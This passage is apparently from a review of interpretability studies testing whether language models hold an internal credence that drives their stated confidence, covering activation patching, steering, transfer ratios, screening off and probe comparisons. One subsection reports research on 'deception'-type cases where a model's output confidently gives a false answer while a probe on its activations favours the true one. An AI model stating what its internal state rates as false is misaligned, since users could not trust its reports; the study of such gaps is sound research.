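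Patching in an activation from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence, and patching in one from a high-confidence question raised it. Both shifts peaked at layer 26 and were larger than those in the comparison swaps. Patching at the final colon produced the same pattern at later layers, but patching at the control token did not.

The post-answer activation must therefore contain something that affects confidence even when copied into a run on an unrelated question. This need not be a single credence, because each swap moves the entire activation, a list of 5,376 numbers, and would move a thousand of Thomson's small causes as easily as one state. Steering is more selective because it changes the activation along only one direction, but that direction is an average difference between two groups and could combine several causes.

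### Cutting the connections between tokens

A language model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones through *attention*. At each layer, the model gives every earlier position a weight and adds information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Setting a weight to zero cuts the connection between two positions at that layer.

If the model computed its confidence at the final colon, cutting the colon off from the question and answer should change many of the confidence reports. When Kumaran and colleagues did this with the ten-label prompt, only about 10% of reports changed, the same as when they cut the colon off from the control token. Cutting it off from the post-answer token also made no difference. More than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between the post-answer token and the colon, so the information may have reached the colon through some of them.

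The researchers therefore cut off every later token at once.

| Connection cut, ten-label prompt | Reports that changed |
|---|---|
| All later tokens from the post-answer token | 20% |
| All later tokens from the last answer token | 50% |
| The same, but leaving the post-answer token connected to it | 20% |
| All later tokens from all answer tokens | 70% |
| The same, but leaving the post-answer token connected to them | 40% |

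Leaving open only the route from the answer through the post-answer token preserved many of the confidence reports, but 40% still changed. If the model relied on this route alone, close to 10% should have changed, as in the control. Information probably also passes directly from the answer to later tokens.

That weakens the case against just-in-time computation. The experiment shows that the model doesn't compute its confidence from scratch at the final colon. But the tokens between the answer and that colon include the request, so the model could still evaluate the answer there, after processing the request.

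A shorter prompt reduces the problem. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the long instructions with a single line asking for a digit from 0 to 9 and cut connections in blocks of 12 layers. Cutting the final colon off from the post-answer token now changed about 21% of reports, peaking at layers 30 to 36. Cutting the colon off from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than the control. Cutting the post-answer token off from the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28.

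These layers suggest that information passes from the answer to the post-answer token and then to the final colon. The effects are modest, since about four in five reports stayed the same even when the direct connection was cut. Information may also have passed between the tokens at layers below the cut, so the method can miss a connection that matters.

Poulis and colleagues' results did not show whether the state just before a reply depends on the earlier state. For confidence, the steering, swap and attention experiments are evidence that it does, at least partly.

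### What the stored state contains

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether stated confidence simply reflects how probable the answer's tokens were when the model produced them. They used six summaries of the tokens' log probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence.

Adding the post-answer activation at layer 40 to the answer probabilities explained another 38% of the variance, for a combined R-squared of about 0.48. The 38% is only what the activation added beyond the answer probabilities, so a probe on the activation alone could explain more.

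Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model stores a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The result shows that stated confidence is more than a linear function of answer probability. But the activation could predict the label partly by encoding the topic's familiarity or the question's difficulty. The answer probabilities also came from the earlier run, in which the confidence instructions came before the question. Kim and Kang found that answer probability depends heavily on the surrounding text, so another prompt might have produced a closer relationship between answer probability and stated confidence.

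The activation's extra contribution peaked around layer 40, well after the layers where intervening at the post-answer token worked best. Most of the information used at the final colon had probably already reached it by layer 40, so the layer with the most decodable information need not be the one that most affects the stated confidence.

Probes could also decode confidence from the control token and from the earlier colon in the request, although steering those positions had no effect. With probes alone, a researcher's only reason to treat the post-answer token as special would have been that confidence became decodable there at earlier layers.

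Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, report a result that is hard to reconcile with an evaluation of fit. They had small models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer a question and then give a confidence from 0 to 99. They measured the tendency towards high confidence as the model's average logit (raw score) for high numbers, such as 85 and 90, minus its average for low numbers, such as 10 and 20.

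Replacing one of Qwen's wrong answers with the right one lowered this difference by an average of 8.50. Replacing it with another plausible wrong answer lowered the difference by 7.71, and using an unrelated answer, such as "board game" for a question about someone's occupation, lowered it by 8.68. If confidence depended on how well the answer fit the question, the right answer should have lowered the difference much less than an unrelated one did.

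But Zhao and colleagues selected questions on which inserting the right answer sharply reduced the model's confidence, so the similarity is weak evidence about questions in general. On those questions, the model may have been confident only in answers it had chosen itself. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) similarly found that the post-answer state is a much better predictor of whether a model will stand by its answer than of whether the answer is right.

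### Other formats, datasets and models

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiments on Gemma, asking it for a number from 0 to 100. The effects again appeared at the post-answer token and, at later layers, at the final colon. They appeared in the same order in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model with 28 layers, although steering had a weaker effect. Qwen used a narrower range of labels, so the researchers had to contrast "Likely" with "Unlikely" instead of the two ends of the scale.

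They also tested Gemma on mathematics problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On MMLU, where Gemma usually reported high confidence, the swaps raised low reports more than they lowered high ones.

Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral that writes out its reasoning before answering, gave more mixed results. It chose "Almost certain" for about 92% of answers. Restoring the post-answer token brought back much of the lost confidence, and swaps shifted the reports, mostly upwards. But replacing that token's activation with an average had no more effect than replacing the control.

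Probes found information about Magistral's confidence throughout its reasoning, with more towards the end. The model could therefore report its confidence without using the post-answer token, even though that token contained enough information to influence the report. For models that reason at length, a realist may have to look for a state spread over many tokens.

### What the order of the prompt implies

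Two prompts that begin with the same tokens have identical activations up to the first token that differs, because later tokens cannot affect earlier activations.

All three of the prompts for Gemma's confidence reports place the request after the answer. Each begins with the same sentence, announcing a question and an answer the model gave earlier. The question, the answer and a line break follow. The text changes only after that, when the prompt asks for a label, a number from 0 to 100 or a digit from 0 to 9. For a given question and answer, the post-answer state is therefore the same in all three. (One practical risk is that some models treat a blank line as a different token from a single line break, so researchers should compare the tokens and not just the visible text.)

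Any difference between the reports must therefore come from the readout. In the measurement model, θᵢ stays fixed while the offset, loading or error changes.

Zhao and colleagues show how large such downstream differences can be. They reworded the request given to Qwen2.5-3B after it had answered and again measured how much inserting the right answer lowered the model's preference for high numbers. For each wording, they also identified the ten parts of the model that contributed most to this effect at the final token.

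| Confidence request | Mean change in preference for high numbers | Top ten parts shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.07 | 10 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | −10.63 | 8 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | −3.75 | 7 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | −3.35 | 6 |

The question and answers were the same under every wording, so the threefold difference in the effect arose after the answer. A realist can describe it as a difference in loadings. The partial overlap suggests that the readout uses many but not all of the same parts under each wording.

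None of this is evidence that a credence exists, because an instrumentalist can accept that all the reports start from the same activations and still deny that the reports depend on one state within those activations.

Rewording the question is a harder test because the post-answer token comes after the question, so its activation can change at every layer. The realist should expect most of the activation to vary with the wording while the part that represents the credence stays about the same, a prediction that could turn out to be false.

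Kumaran and colleagues kept the wording fixed within each format, so they did not test small paraphrases. They also leave open what would happen if a prompt told the model to respond "uncertainly" or "confidently". Such an instruction could affect only the readout if it came after the answer, but could also change the stored state if it came before.

Their data do include one change in prompt order. In the run that produced the answers, the confidence instructions came at the start of the prompt, and the model also rated its confidence during that run. These ratings correlated at 0.63 with those it gave when the request came last. The model always chose its most probable token, so random sampling cannot explain why the ratings differed. Comparing the post-answer activations from the two runs would show whether the stored state had changed or only the readout.

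The same detail limits the claim that the model computes its confidence while answering. In the main experiments, the model processed an answer it had already given, introduced by a sentence saying that it had given that answer. That sentence doesn't mention confidence, but it may still prompt the model to check the answer. To test ordinary answering, researchers would have to intervene while the model answers a question with no earlier mention of confidence or of a previous answer.

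### From repeated experiments to a shared state

The results for labels and numbers show that the post-answer token affects both kinds of report, but not that both depend on the same part of its activation. One direction might drive the choice of label and another the choice of number, and every experiment would still succeed when repeated separately for each format.

A label run and a number run with the same question and answer have identical post-answer activations. Copying the activation from the label run into the number run would therefore change nothing, so it can't show whether the two formats share a cause. Researchers need an intervention that could change the stated number, such as steering with a direction fitted to labels or copying in the activation from a differently worded question.

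## Testing whether different wordings use the same internal cause

Interventions under one wording show that an internal state affects the confidence a model states under that wording. Confidence stated under another wording might depend on a different state. Researchers could test this by moving a state from a run with one wording into a run with another. They could also hold the state fixed and check whether reports under different wordings still rise and fall together from question to question. No study published up to late 2026 seems to have done either for confidence, although a few experiments come close.

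### Swapping states between wordings

Suppose researchers have two wordings, A and B, of every question. They choose one question on which the model is confident under both wordings and a second on which it is doubtful under both. They run the first question under wording A, copy the activation at the post-answer token, and insert it into a run of the second question under wording B. If reported confidence has the same internal cause under both wordings, the model should report higher confidence on the second question than it did before.

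Researchers need two comparisons to judge the size of the rise. In a *same-wording swap*, they take the activation from the confident question under wording B instead, which shows how much a swap at this position can raise the reported confidence when the wording stays the same. In a *same-confidence swap*, they take it from another doubtful question under wording A, which measures any disturbance caused merely by inserting an activation from a different prompt.

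The rewording has to come before the post-answer token, because rewording only the confidence request leaves that activation unchanged. For requests, researchers can instead fit a direction v of length 1 to the reports under request A and exchange only the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h + (v·d − v·h)v

Here h is the activation in the receiving run and d is the activation in the donor run. The researchers then check whether this exchange changes the reports under request B as much as an exchange along a direction fitted to B's own reports does. The seven requests that Xia and colleagues wrote would suit this test.

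Researchers could also swap activations at the last token of the prompt. But late layers at that token already encode the number or label the model is about to give, so a swap might only copy the donor's report.

Swapping activations between two wordings of the same question would give direct evidence about cases like titanium. Suppose the model reports 0.9 under wording A and 0.3 under wording B, and researchers copy the post-answer activation from the first run into the second. If the report rises towards 0.9, the wording has changed the stored state, which counts against a credence that stays the same across wordings. If the report stays near 0.3, even though swaps between different questions do move it, the difference arises in the readout, as the realist supposes.

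### A transfer ratio

Let S(A→B) be the average report under wording B after a swap from confident questions under wording A, minus the average after a swap from doubtful questions under wording A. S(B→B) is the same difference when the donors also use wording B. The transfer ratio is

T = S(A→B) / S(B→B)

The numbers in this table are invented. The receiving questions are the same throughout, and their average report without a swap is 0.30.

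| Wording of donor | Confidence of donor | Average report after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| B | High | 0.52 |
| B | Low | 0.32 |
| A | High | 0.50 |
| A | Low | 0.35 |

S(B→B) is 0.20 and S(A→B) is 0.15, so T is 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the effect carries over to the other wording. Without the same-confidence swaps, researchers would have divided a rise of 0.20 by a rise of 0.22 and got 0.91. That figure is too high because an activation from wording A raises reported confidence by 0.05 even when it comes from a question the model is unsure about.

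In the measurement model, wording B's offset and loading affect both swaps equally and cancel out, so the realist can't attribute a low ratio to distortion from wording B. If a single credence lies behind both wordings, and researchers use the same donor questions under each, the ratio should be close to 1 in both directions.

Thomson's many small causes can also produce a ratio of 1 if researchers swap the whole activation, because every small cause moves with it. Swapping the activation along only one direction is more informative. Suppose wording A depends on 810 of 1,000 equal causes, wording B depends on 640, and they share 518. In the ideal case, a swap that carries only A's causes changes B's report by 518/640, or 0.81, of what B's own causes would. A swap that carries only B's causes changes A's report by 518/810, or 0.64, of what A's own causes would. If there are many small causes,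 the ratios should therefore be below 1 and depend on which wording's causes are carried over.

The ratio T measures how interchangeable the states are, but not how much of the model's confidence they explain. If confident and doubtful questions normally differ by 0.60 under wording B, a same-wording effect of 0.20 accounts for only a third of that difference. T also becomes unreliable when the same-wording effect is small. With an effect of 0.02, an error of 0.01 in S(A→B) would change T by 0.5.

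### Holding the state fixed

In the second test, called *screening off*, researchers ask many questions under several wordings and set the candidate state to the same value in every run. If that state is the common mediator, fixing it blocks the question's effect on confidence, so reports under different wordings should no longer be correlated across questions. This resembles local independence, except that researchers set the value themselves instead of finding questions that already share it.

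Researchers should measure the result with covariance, the average product of two reports' deviations from their means, rather than correlation, because correlation divides covariance by the spread of the reports, which also shrinks when the state is fixed. In another invented example, two wordings both have loadings of 1. The variance of the credence is 0.04, that of a second shared cause is 0.01, and that of each wording's own error is 0.01, and all of these sources vary independently.

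| Quantity | Normal runs | Credence held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of the two reports | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Variance of each report | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Correlation | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The credence accounts for 80% of the covariance, but the correlation is still 0.50 without it. The other 20% must come from something else that both wordings use.

An intervention that broke the model by making every report 50 would also pass this test, because the covariance would be zero. Researchers should check that the reports rise under every wording as the state is set to low, medium and high values, and that holding an unrelated direction constant leaves most of the covariance in place.

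Kumaran and colleagues carried out part of this procedure when they replaced the post-answer activation with an average. They measured how much this disrupted Gemma's labels and numbers, but not whether the two were still correlated across questions. Any remaining correlation would mean that information must have reached both reports by another route. If the correlation disappeared, the whole activation would be a common mediator, and researchers could then fix one direction at a time to see whether a single state within it is enough to explain the correlation.

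### Steering between confidence requests

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test across requests in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They studied three models with 32 billion parameters that write out long reasoning before they answer. Whenever the reasoning reached a possible answer, they added an unfinished sentence such as "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They also tried one version with a number from 1 to 100 and another with a choice of "low", "medium" or "high".

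For each request, Cheng and colleagues found a direction by subtracting the average activation for low-confidence answers from the average for high-confidence ones. On problems from a mathematics competition, all three directions steered the confidence the model reported on the scale from 0 to 9. In the middle and later layers, the directions from the other two requests worked about as well as the scale's own direction, but they weakened near the last layers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in wording matter more there.

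Steering digits with a direction built from "low" and "high" is evidence of a shared cause across formats, because the direction cannot do this just by favouring particular words. But the test runs only one way, because the researchers did not use the directions to steer reports on the other two scales. They also took the directions from the last token of the request, after the model had read what kind of reply to give, so a direction may represent the top of whatever scale the request mentions.

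The steering was also strong. In the main tests, Cheng and colleagues added a vector as long as the average activation, whereas Kumaran and colleagues used 6% or 15% of that length. General disruption is a less likely explanation, though, because Cheng and colleagues also tested a comparison direction, built from the difference between the last answer in the reasoning and earlier ones. The gap between steering up and steering down was only 0.6 to 1.2 points on the scale from 0 to 9 for this direction, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence direction.

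### The parts that produce high numbers

Zhao and colleagues compared which parts of a model contribute to its stated confidence under different requests. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each token position separately. The researchers treated these parts as points in a graph and connected two points wherever the output of one can reach the input of the other. Qwen2.5-3B has 527,743 such connections and Llama-3.2-3B has 693,267.

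Patching each connection separately would take too many runs, so they used an estimate. They ran the model on its own wrong answer and again with the right answer in its place. For a connection from part a to part b, they calculated

score = (a's output with the wrong answer − a's output with the right answer) × sensitivity to b's input

The sensitivity is how much the model's preference for high numbers changes when b's input changes slightly. The researchers averaged it over five points between the two runs, because a part that is already fully active can seem unimportant at any single point. They then added up the scores of each part's connections and averaged the totals over questions.

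A small share of the connections accounted for most of the effect. When Zhao and colleagues kept only 2,000 to 3,000 of them, at least 70% of the effect remained, and this figure levelled off above 85% as they kept more. Removing the top 3,000, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. In Qwen, most of the top-ranked parts were MLP blocks in layers 24 to 35, and eight of the top ten were the same on all three question sets.

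Zhao and colleagues then repeated the search on Qwen, changing one thing each time. The table shows how many top-ranked parts stayed the same.

| Change | Top five shared | Top ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| Request: "How certain are you that it is correct?" | 4 | 8 |
| Request: "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | 3 | 7 |
| Request: "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | 4 | 6 |
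| Inserted answer: another name for the right one | – | 9 |
| Inserted answer: a plausible wrong one | – | 10 |
| Inserted answer: an unrelated one | – | 7 |
| Measure: recall of the fact instead of confidence | – | 3 |
| Questions: those on which the right answer raises confidence | – | 0 |

Some of the overlap between requests could be due to chance. Layers 24 to 35 contain only 12 MLP blocks, and eight of the original top ten are among them. Two random sets of eight from those 12 would share 5.3 blocks on average. Each block also adds a whole vector to the activation, so two requests could use the same block but different directions in its output. Still, the last two rows show that a large overlap isn't guaranteed.

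The last row is also some evidence against the realist view. Zhao and colleagues built the original circuit from questions where inserting the right answer lowered confidence, and they expected different parts to be responsible where inserting it raised confidence. But if one credence drives the reports, it should raise and lower them through much the same parts. The result would be weaker evidence if the ranking used signed scores, because parts that raised confidence in one case and lowered it in the other would fall from the top of the list to the bottom.

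All of this concerns the last token of the prompt, which comes after the confidence request, so it is about the readout. Two requests could share much of their readout even if several separate states fed into it.

### A credence or a preference for high numbers

A shared cause may also not be a credence. Inserting a wrong answer lowered the model's preference for high numbers about as much as inserting the right one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit depends on the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct, and that it may make high confidence the default. Kumaran similarly interprets stated confidence as a sign of how ready a model is to stand by its answer.

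Zhao and colleagues also reduced calibration error by steering against the circuit, from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen on one question set. This doesn't establish that different wordings share an internal cause, because lowering every confidence report by the same amount can improve an overconfident model's calibration.

Successful steering also does not show that a direction represents a credence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* describes a direction that steers stated confidence. It was built from the same questions under 11 framings that instructed the model to express different levels of confidence. On the realist reading, the credence should stay the same across framings because the question does. The direction may therefore capture the distortion that the realist wants to separate from the credence.

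The simplest further test to distinguish the possibilities is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be wrong. Raising its credence in the answer should lower the number it gives, whereas strengthening a preference for high numbers should raise it.

| Test | Credence in the answer | Preference for high numbers | Readiness to stand by the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the state, then ask how likely the answer is to be wrong | Number falls | Number rises | Number falls |
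| Raise the state, then ask for a verbal label | Label becomes more confident | Little change | Label becomes more confident |
| Insert an answer the model did not choose but considers equally likely | State stays about the same | State stays about the same | State falls |
| Give strong evidence against the answer, but tell the model to keep it | State falls | State stays about the same | State may stay high |

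A constant preference for high numbers is unlikely to explain Kumaran and colleagues' results, because it would not change when activations were swapped between questions, but the reported confidence did. Cheng and colleagues' transfer from verbal labels to digits also counts against a preference for numerals alone. Readiness to stand by an answer is harder to rule out, because a model will usually be readier to stand by an answer it considers likely to be correct. The last two tests in the table are meant to distinguish this readiness from the model's estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct.

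### A design from research on authority

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) addresses a different question but shows how such experiments can work. The researchers put false claims in the prompt, such as that grass is purple, and recorded whether models' answers followed the claim or what they had learned in training. The prompt stated the claim either with high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or as an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim in 90% of cases when it was stated with high authority and in 14% when it was presented as a rumour.

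The researchers expressed authority through five types of cue: the wording of the claim, the credibility of its source, cited evidence, consensus and first-person confidence. For each type, they found a direction by comparing high- and low-authority prompts in which the claim was true, then used it to steer the model on prompts with the other types of cue. Because the claims were true, the direction could not simply reflect which answer the model was about to choose when a claim conflicted with its knowledge.

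Directions from the first four types of cue worked across those types in both Qwen and Llama. In Qwen, changing the first-person cue from "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered the model's behaviour by only about 0.01, and the direction from this contrast had little effect under any type of cue. But directions from the other types could still change Qwen's choices in prompts with first-person confidence.

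The confidence here belongs to the person making the claim, so the result isn't evidence about the model's own credence. But it shows why researchers should test transfer between wordings both ways. If they had only taken the direction from first-person confidence and tried it on the other cues, they might have concluded that the cues use separate mechanisms. The reverse test shows that the confidence prompts do respond to directions taken from the other cues. The confidence contrast apparently had almost no effect to transfer, which would put the denominator of a transfer ratio close to zero.

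Shih and colleagues also swapped activation values along the authority direction between matched prompts, at eight layers in the same run. They added the effects of the high-to-low and low-to-high swaps, then divided the total by the normal gap in behaviour. The result was 68% for Qwen, 56% for Llama and 30% for OLMo, compared with almost zero for random directions. A complete exchange would score 200%, because each swap would cover the whole gap, so even Qwen's result is about a third of the maximum.

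They then tested the direction from the colour questions on questions about what objects are made of. On these questions, the material direction scored 57% and the colour direction 9%, a transfer ratio of about 0.15. On colour questions, the colour direction scored 74% and the material direction 21%, a ratio of about 0.29. But when they inserted values from colour prompts along the material direction, the score was 68%, so the values transferred far better than the direction did.

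For confidence, that pattern would suggest that two wordings express high and low confidence on a similar scale but along different directions. It would not show that the scale is graded. Shih and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the individual values with the averages for high and low authority, so a switch with two settings could have produced their results. Researchers looking for a credence should use donors at several levels and check that a donor at 0.7 moves the report less than one at 0.9.

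A further experiment, on facts about states and countries, gives a reason not to rely on probes. Adding redundant statements to the prompt reduced authority's effect on behaviour from 0.45 to 0.12 for countries and from 0.49 to 0.07 for states, but about 90% of the internal difference between high and low authority remained. A confidence probe could likewise transfer perfectly to a new wording even if the model hardly uses what the probe detects when given that wording.

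### Dormant pathways

Swapping part of an activation can create a cause that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this with a tiny network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The first number has no effect on the output, the second is *dormant* because it is always 0, and the third carries the signal.

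Suppose x is 0.3 in the receiving run and 0.9 in the donor. Researchers swap values along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The receiving run's activation changes from (0.3, 0, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.3), and its output becomes 2 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9, the same as the donor's. The swap appears to have moved the signal, but the third number, which normally carries it, hasn't changed. The output changed because the swap added half the difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to the normally dormant second number.

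Screening off along this direction fails in the same way. If researchers fix the activation along it at the value it has when x is 0.5, the output is 0.5 for every input, so the direction looks like the only cause even though it isn't. Applying both tests to the same direction therefore doesn't prevent this error.

The problem also arises in real language models. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. They searched one MLP block for a direction that would make the model favour "John" over "Mary". Patching along it removed 47% of the preference for "Mary", yet patching the whole block removed none. After they took out the part of the direction that could not affect later computation, patching along it removed only 13.5% of the preference.

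These two checks could also be applied to confidence. Patching a whole activation should have an effect at least comparable to patching the direction within it, and the direction's effect should survive the removal of any part that later layers cannot use. Makelov and colleagues consider the risk lower for activations that pass between layers than for those inside MLP blocks, where at least three quarters of the dimensions in GPT-2 Small have no effect on the block's output. Patching along a direction between layers replaced the preference for "Mary" with a weaker one for "John", even after the part that later layers cannot use was removed. Kumaran and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both steered activations between layers and used differences between averages instead of searching for the direction with the largest effect, so their results are less exposed to this objection.

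### Mappings that can fit anything

To say that an internal state is a credence, researchers need a map from activations to credence values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025) prove that if such maps can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. With a complex enough map, researchers could find a "credence" in almost any model, including one whose reports had many separate causes.

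Requiring the map to be linear avoids this, but Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of a causal match doesn't require linearity. Without this restriction, researchers have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for keeping it. The paper notes that no pretrained large language model was then known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained on simpler tasks have done so. Some linear features also need more than one dimension.

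Even a few extra directions can give researchers too much freedom to find an effect. When Shih and colleagues swapped two directions instead of one, the average effect rose from 33% to 69% of the normal gap on new questions. But when they shuffled the authority labels before finding the directions, the effect was at least as large in all 99 attempts. The second direction influenced the model's choices, but there was no evidence that it was related to authority.

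A cross-wording test limits this freedom if researchers choose the map under wording A and then apply it under wording B without refitting. As a control, they should fit another map to shuffled confidence reports by the same procedure and test it the same way. Swapping the whole activation requires no map, so it avoids the objection, but it can't distinguish one state from many.

### Backup pathways

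The opposite error is to miss a real cause because another part of the model compensates for it. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others in which normally inactive parts of a language model became active when the researchers disabled an earlier part. Patching can then make the disabled part seem unimportant. Patching can also miss a cause when the model holds copies of the same information elsewhere. Kumaran and colleagues use this to explain why replacing Magistral's post-answer activation had no more effect than replacing the control.

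The transfer ratio stays the same if a backup route halves the effect of both the cross-wording and the same-wording swap. It changes only if one wording provides more of a backup than the other, for instance because a longer instruction gives the model more tokens in which to store copies.

Screening off is more vulnerable to copies of the credence. If researchers fix the credence at the post-answer token but a copy remains at the last answer token, reports under different wordings will still vary together, which would look like evidence of a second cause. Researchers can fix the credence at both positions at once, and a realist can reasonably count the copies as one state.

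Researchers should limit how much of the model they fix, because fixing enough of it would remove every trace of the question, and the covariance would vanish whether or not there was a credence. They should choose the positions and directions using some wordings, then run the test on others. They should also check that the model can still answer the question normally while the candidate state is fixed, because a credence in an answer is only part of the information the model needs to answer the question.

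## Whether internal readings agree with outputs and decisions

Few experiments move a confidence state from one prompt to another. Researchers have more often compared a probe's reading with the model's output on the same question. If one credence lies behind a model's confidence, the probe's reading, the stated confidence and the decision to answer or pass should all be related, though how closely is less obvious.

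### Three kinds of disagreement

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, asked why a model's output can favour a false answer while a probe on its activations favours the true one. In their example, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a high probability, but the probe rates "no" as more likely. Earlier researchers had compared such cases to human deception, in which a person knows one thing and says another.

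Liu and colleagues tested two early open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on three sets of factual questions, each with two possible answers. A linear probe on the last layer estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

- *Confabulation*: the model's output is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- *"Deception"*: the output is confident and wrong, while the probe is confident and right. The quotation marks signal that no intent is implied.
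- *Heterogeneity*: the output is more accurate on some questions and the probe on others.

"Deception" was common only on CREAK, a set of crowdsourced true and false claims. On that set, the models' own answers were right 50% to 51% of the time, which is about chance, and the probe also made many errors.

A weighted average of the probe's probability and the model's output probability was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six model–dataset pairs. For GPT-J on science questions, accuracy was 84.1% for the output, 88.6% for the probe and 90.5% for the average. Liu and colleagues conclude that the output and probe predictions mostly come from different pathways. But averaging would also help if both were noisy readings of one state, because averaging two noisy readings usually reduces the error.

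The probe was also trained on labels marking which answers were correct, and these may not match the model's credences. Each experiment used a single prompt template, so the results don't show whether the disagreements would persist if the prompt were reworded.

### What agreement should mean

A probe's reading and an output can agree in ranking or in value, just as a probe's scores can under two wordings. The reading and the output can also be *derivable from one state*, meaning that, apart from noise, both depend on the same internal quantity.

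Different measures of confidence are unlikely to give the same values, because their scales work differently. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several measures on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Answer probability was the best calibrated and stated numbers were the worst, so their values cannot have matched.

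The realist needs only for the readings to be derivable from one state, and such readings can agree weakly. In the measurement model, two readings that each have a loading of 0.6 on the same credence correlate at only 0.36. A low correlation counts against the realist only if the remaining variation has systematic causes other than that credence.

A high correlation can also be misleading if researchers pool easy and hard questions. Suppose a probe's reading and the model's stated confidence both average 0.8 on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones. Within each group, the two measures are unrelated, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the groups are the same size, the difference between the group averages adds 0.04 to the covariance and to each measure's variance. Each measure's total variance is then 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, so the correlation over all questions is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8.

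A credence should be lower on hard questions, as a realist may point out, but many other internal quantities also vary with difficulty. Researchers therefore learn more from correlations among questions of similar difficulty, or from comparisons between competing answers to one question.

### A test of three formats

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared stated confidence, probes and agreement among sampled answers. They pre-registered the hypotheses and success criteria for the main tests. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of 500 questions, three on factual recall and three on mathematics.

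They asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice to answer or pass. In the last format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass earned nothing. They had predicted that every pair of formats would have a rank correlation of at least 0.60.

| Pair of formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
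| Number and choice | −0.069 |
| Label and choice | 0.247 |

One reason for the low correlations is that 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with anything else. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, gave confidence at the top of the scale on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 for correctness, while probes on its activations reached 0.62 to 0.84. When stated confidence varies this little, its failure to agree with a probe is weak evidence about whether the two share a cause.

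The choices in the Qwen study are harder to explain. If a model has a credence of p, answering earns it p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 2/3. A model with a credence of 0.9 should therefore always answer. Yet when the models gave a confidence number of 90 or more, they passed 26.8% of the time.

The correlation between number and choice was slightly negative, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.111 to −0.030. A realist could not explain this by inflated numbers if the inflation preserved their order, because passes should then still be more common at lower numbers and the correlation should be positive. Differences between models could explain it. Ghosh and colleagues give one correlation per pair of formats for the whole study, so if the models that gave the highest numbers also passed most often, the overall correlation could be negative even if it was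 positive within each model.

### From 0.086 to 0.83

Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on the last token of the question prompt to predict whether ten sampled answers would differ in meaning more than usual. This label describes the model's own behaviour, so it is closer to a credence than a label for correctness would be. Over all test questions, the probe's reading and the raw stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.086. After the researchers calibrated both measures separately for each model and question set, the correlation rose to 0.83.

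They attribute most of the higher figure to differences in difficulty between question sets. Calibration can produce this effect because it replaces a raw score with the accuracy of answers that had similar scores. If a measure is uninformative on one set of questions, calibration gives every answer in that set roughly the set's average accuracy, perhaps 0.2 on a hard set and 0.7 on an easy one. Two uninformative measures would then agree almost perfectly over all the sets, even though neither distinguishes between answers within any set.

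But the 0.086 may be too low, because raw scores can have a different offset in each model and question set, which would hide any agreement within the sets. Calculating correlations within each set avoids both problems. The study reports that probe scores and agreement among samples were moderately correlated in most sets, but stated confidence had little relation to either when all the sets were pooled.

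A well-calibrated measure can likewise be a poor one. On the 842 questions with all three measures available, calibrated stated confidence had the lowest calibration error, mostly because it stayed near the average accuracy of 28%. Its *resolution*, or how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from that average, was about half that of agreement among samples.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared the probes with a simple classifier trained on word counts from the question, with rarer words given more weight. At the earliest layer where each probe reached an AUROC of 0.65, the probe did no better than this classifier in nine of 11 tests on factual recall. For the 7-billion-parameter chat model on questions about popular subjects, the probe scored 0.796 and the classifier 0.838.

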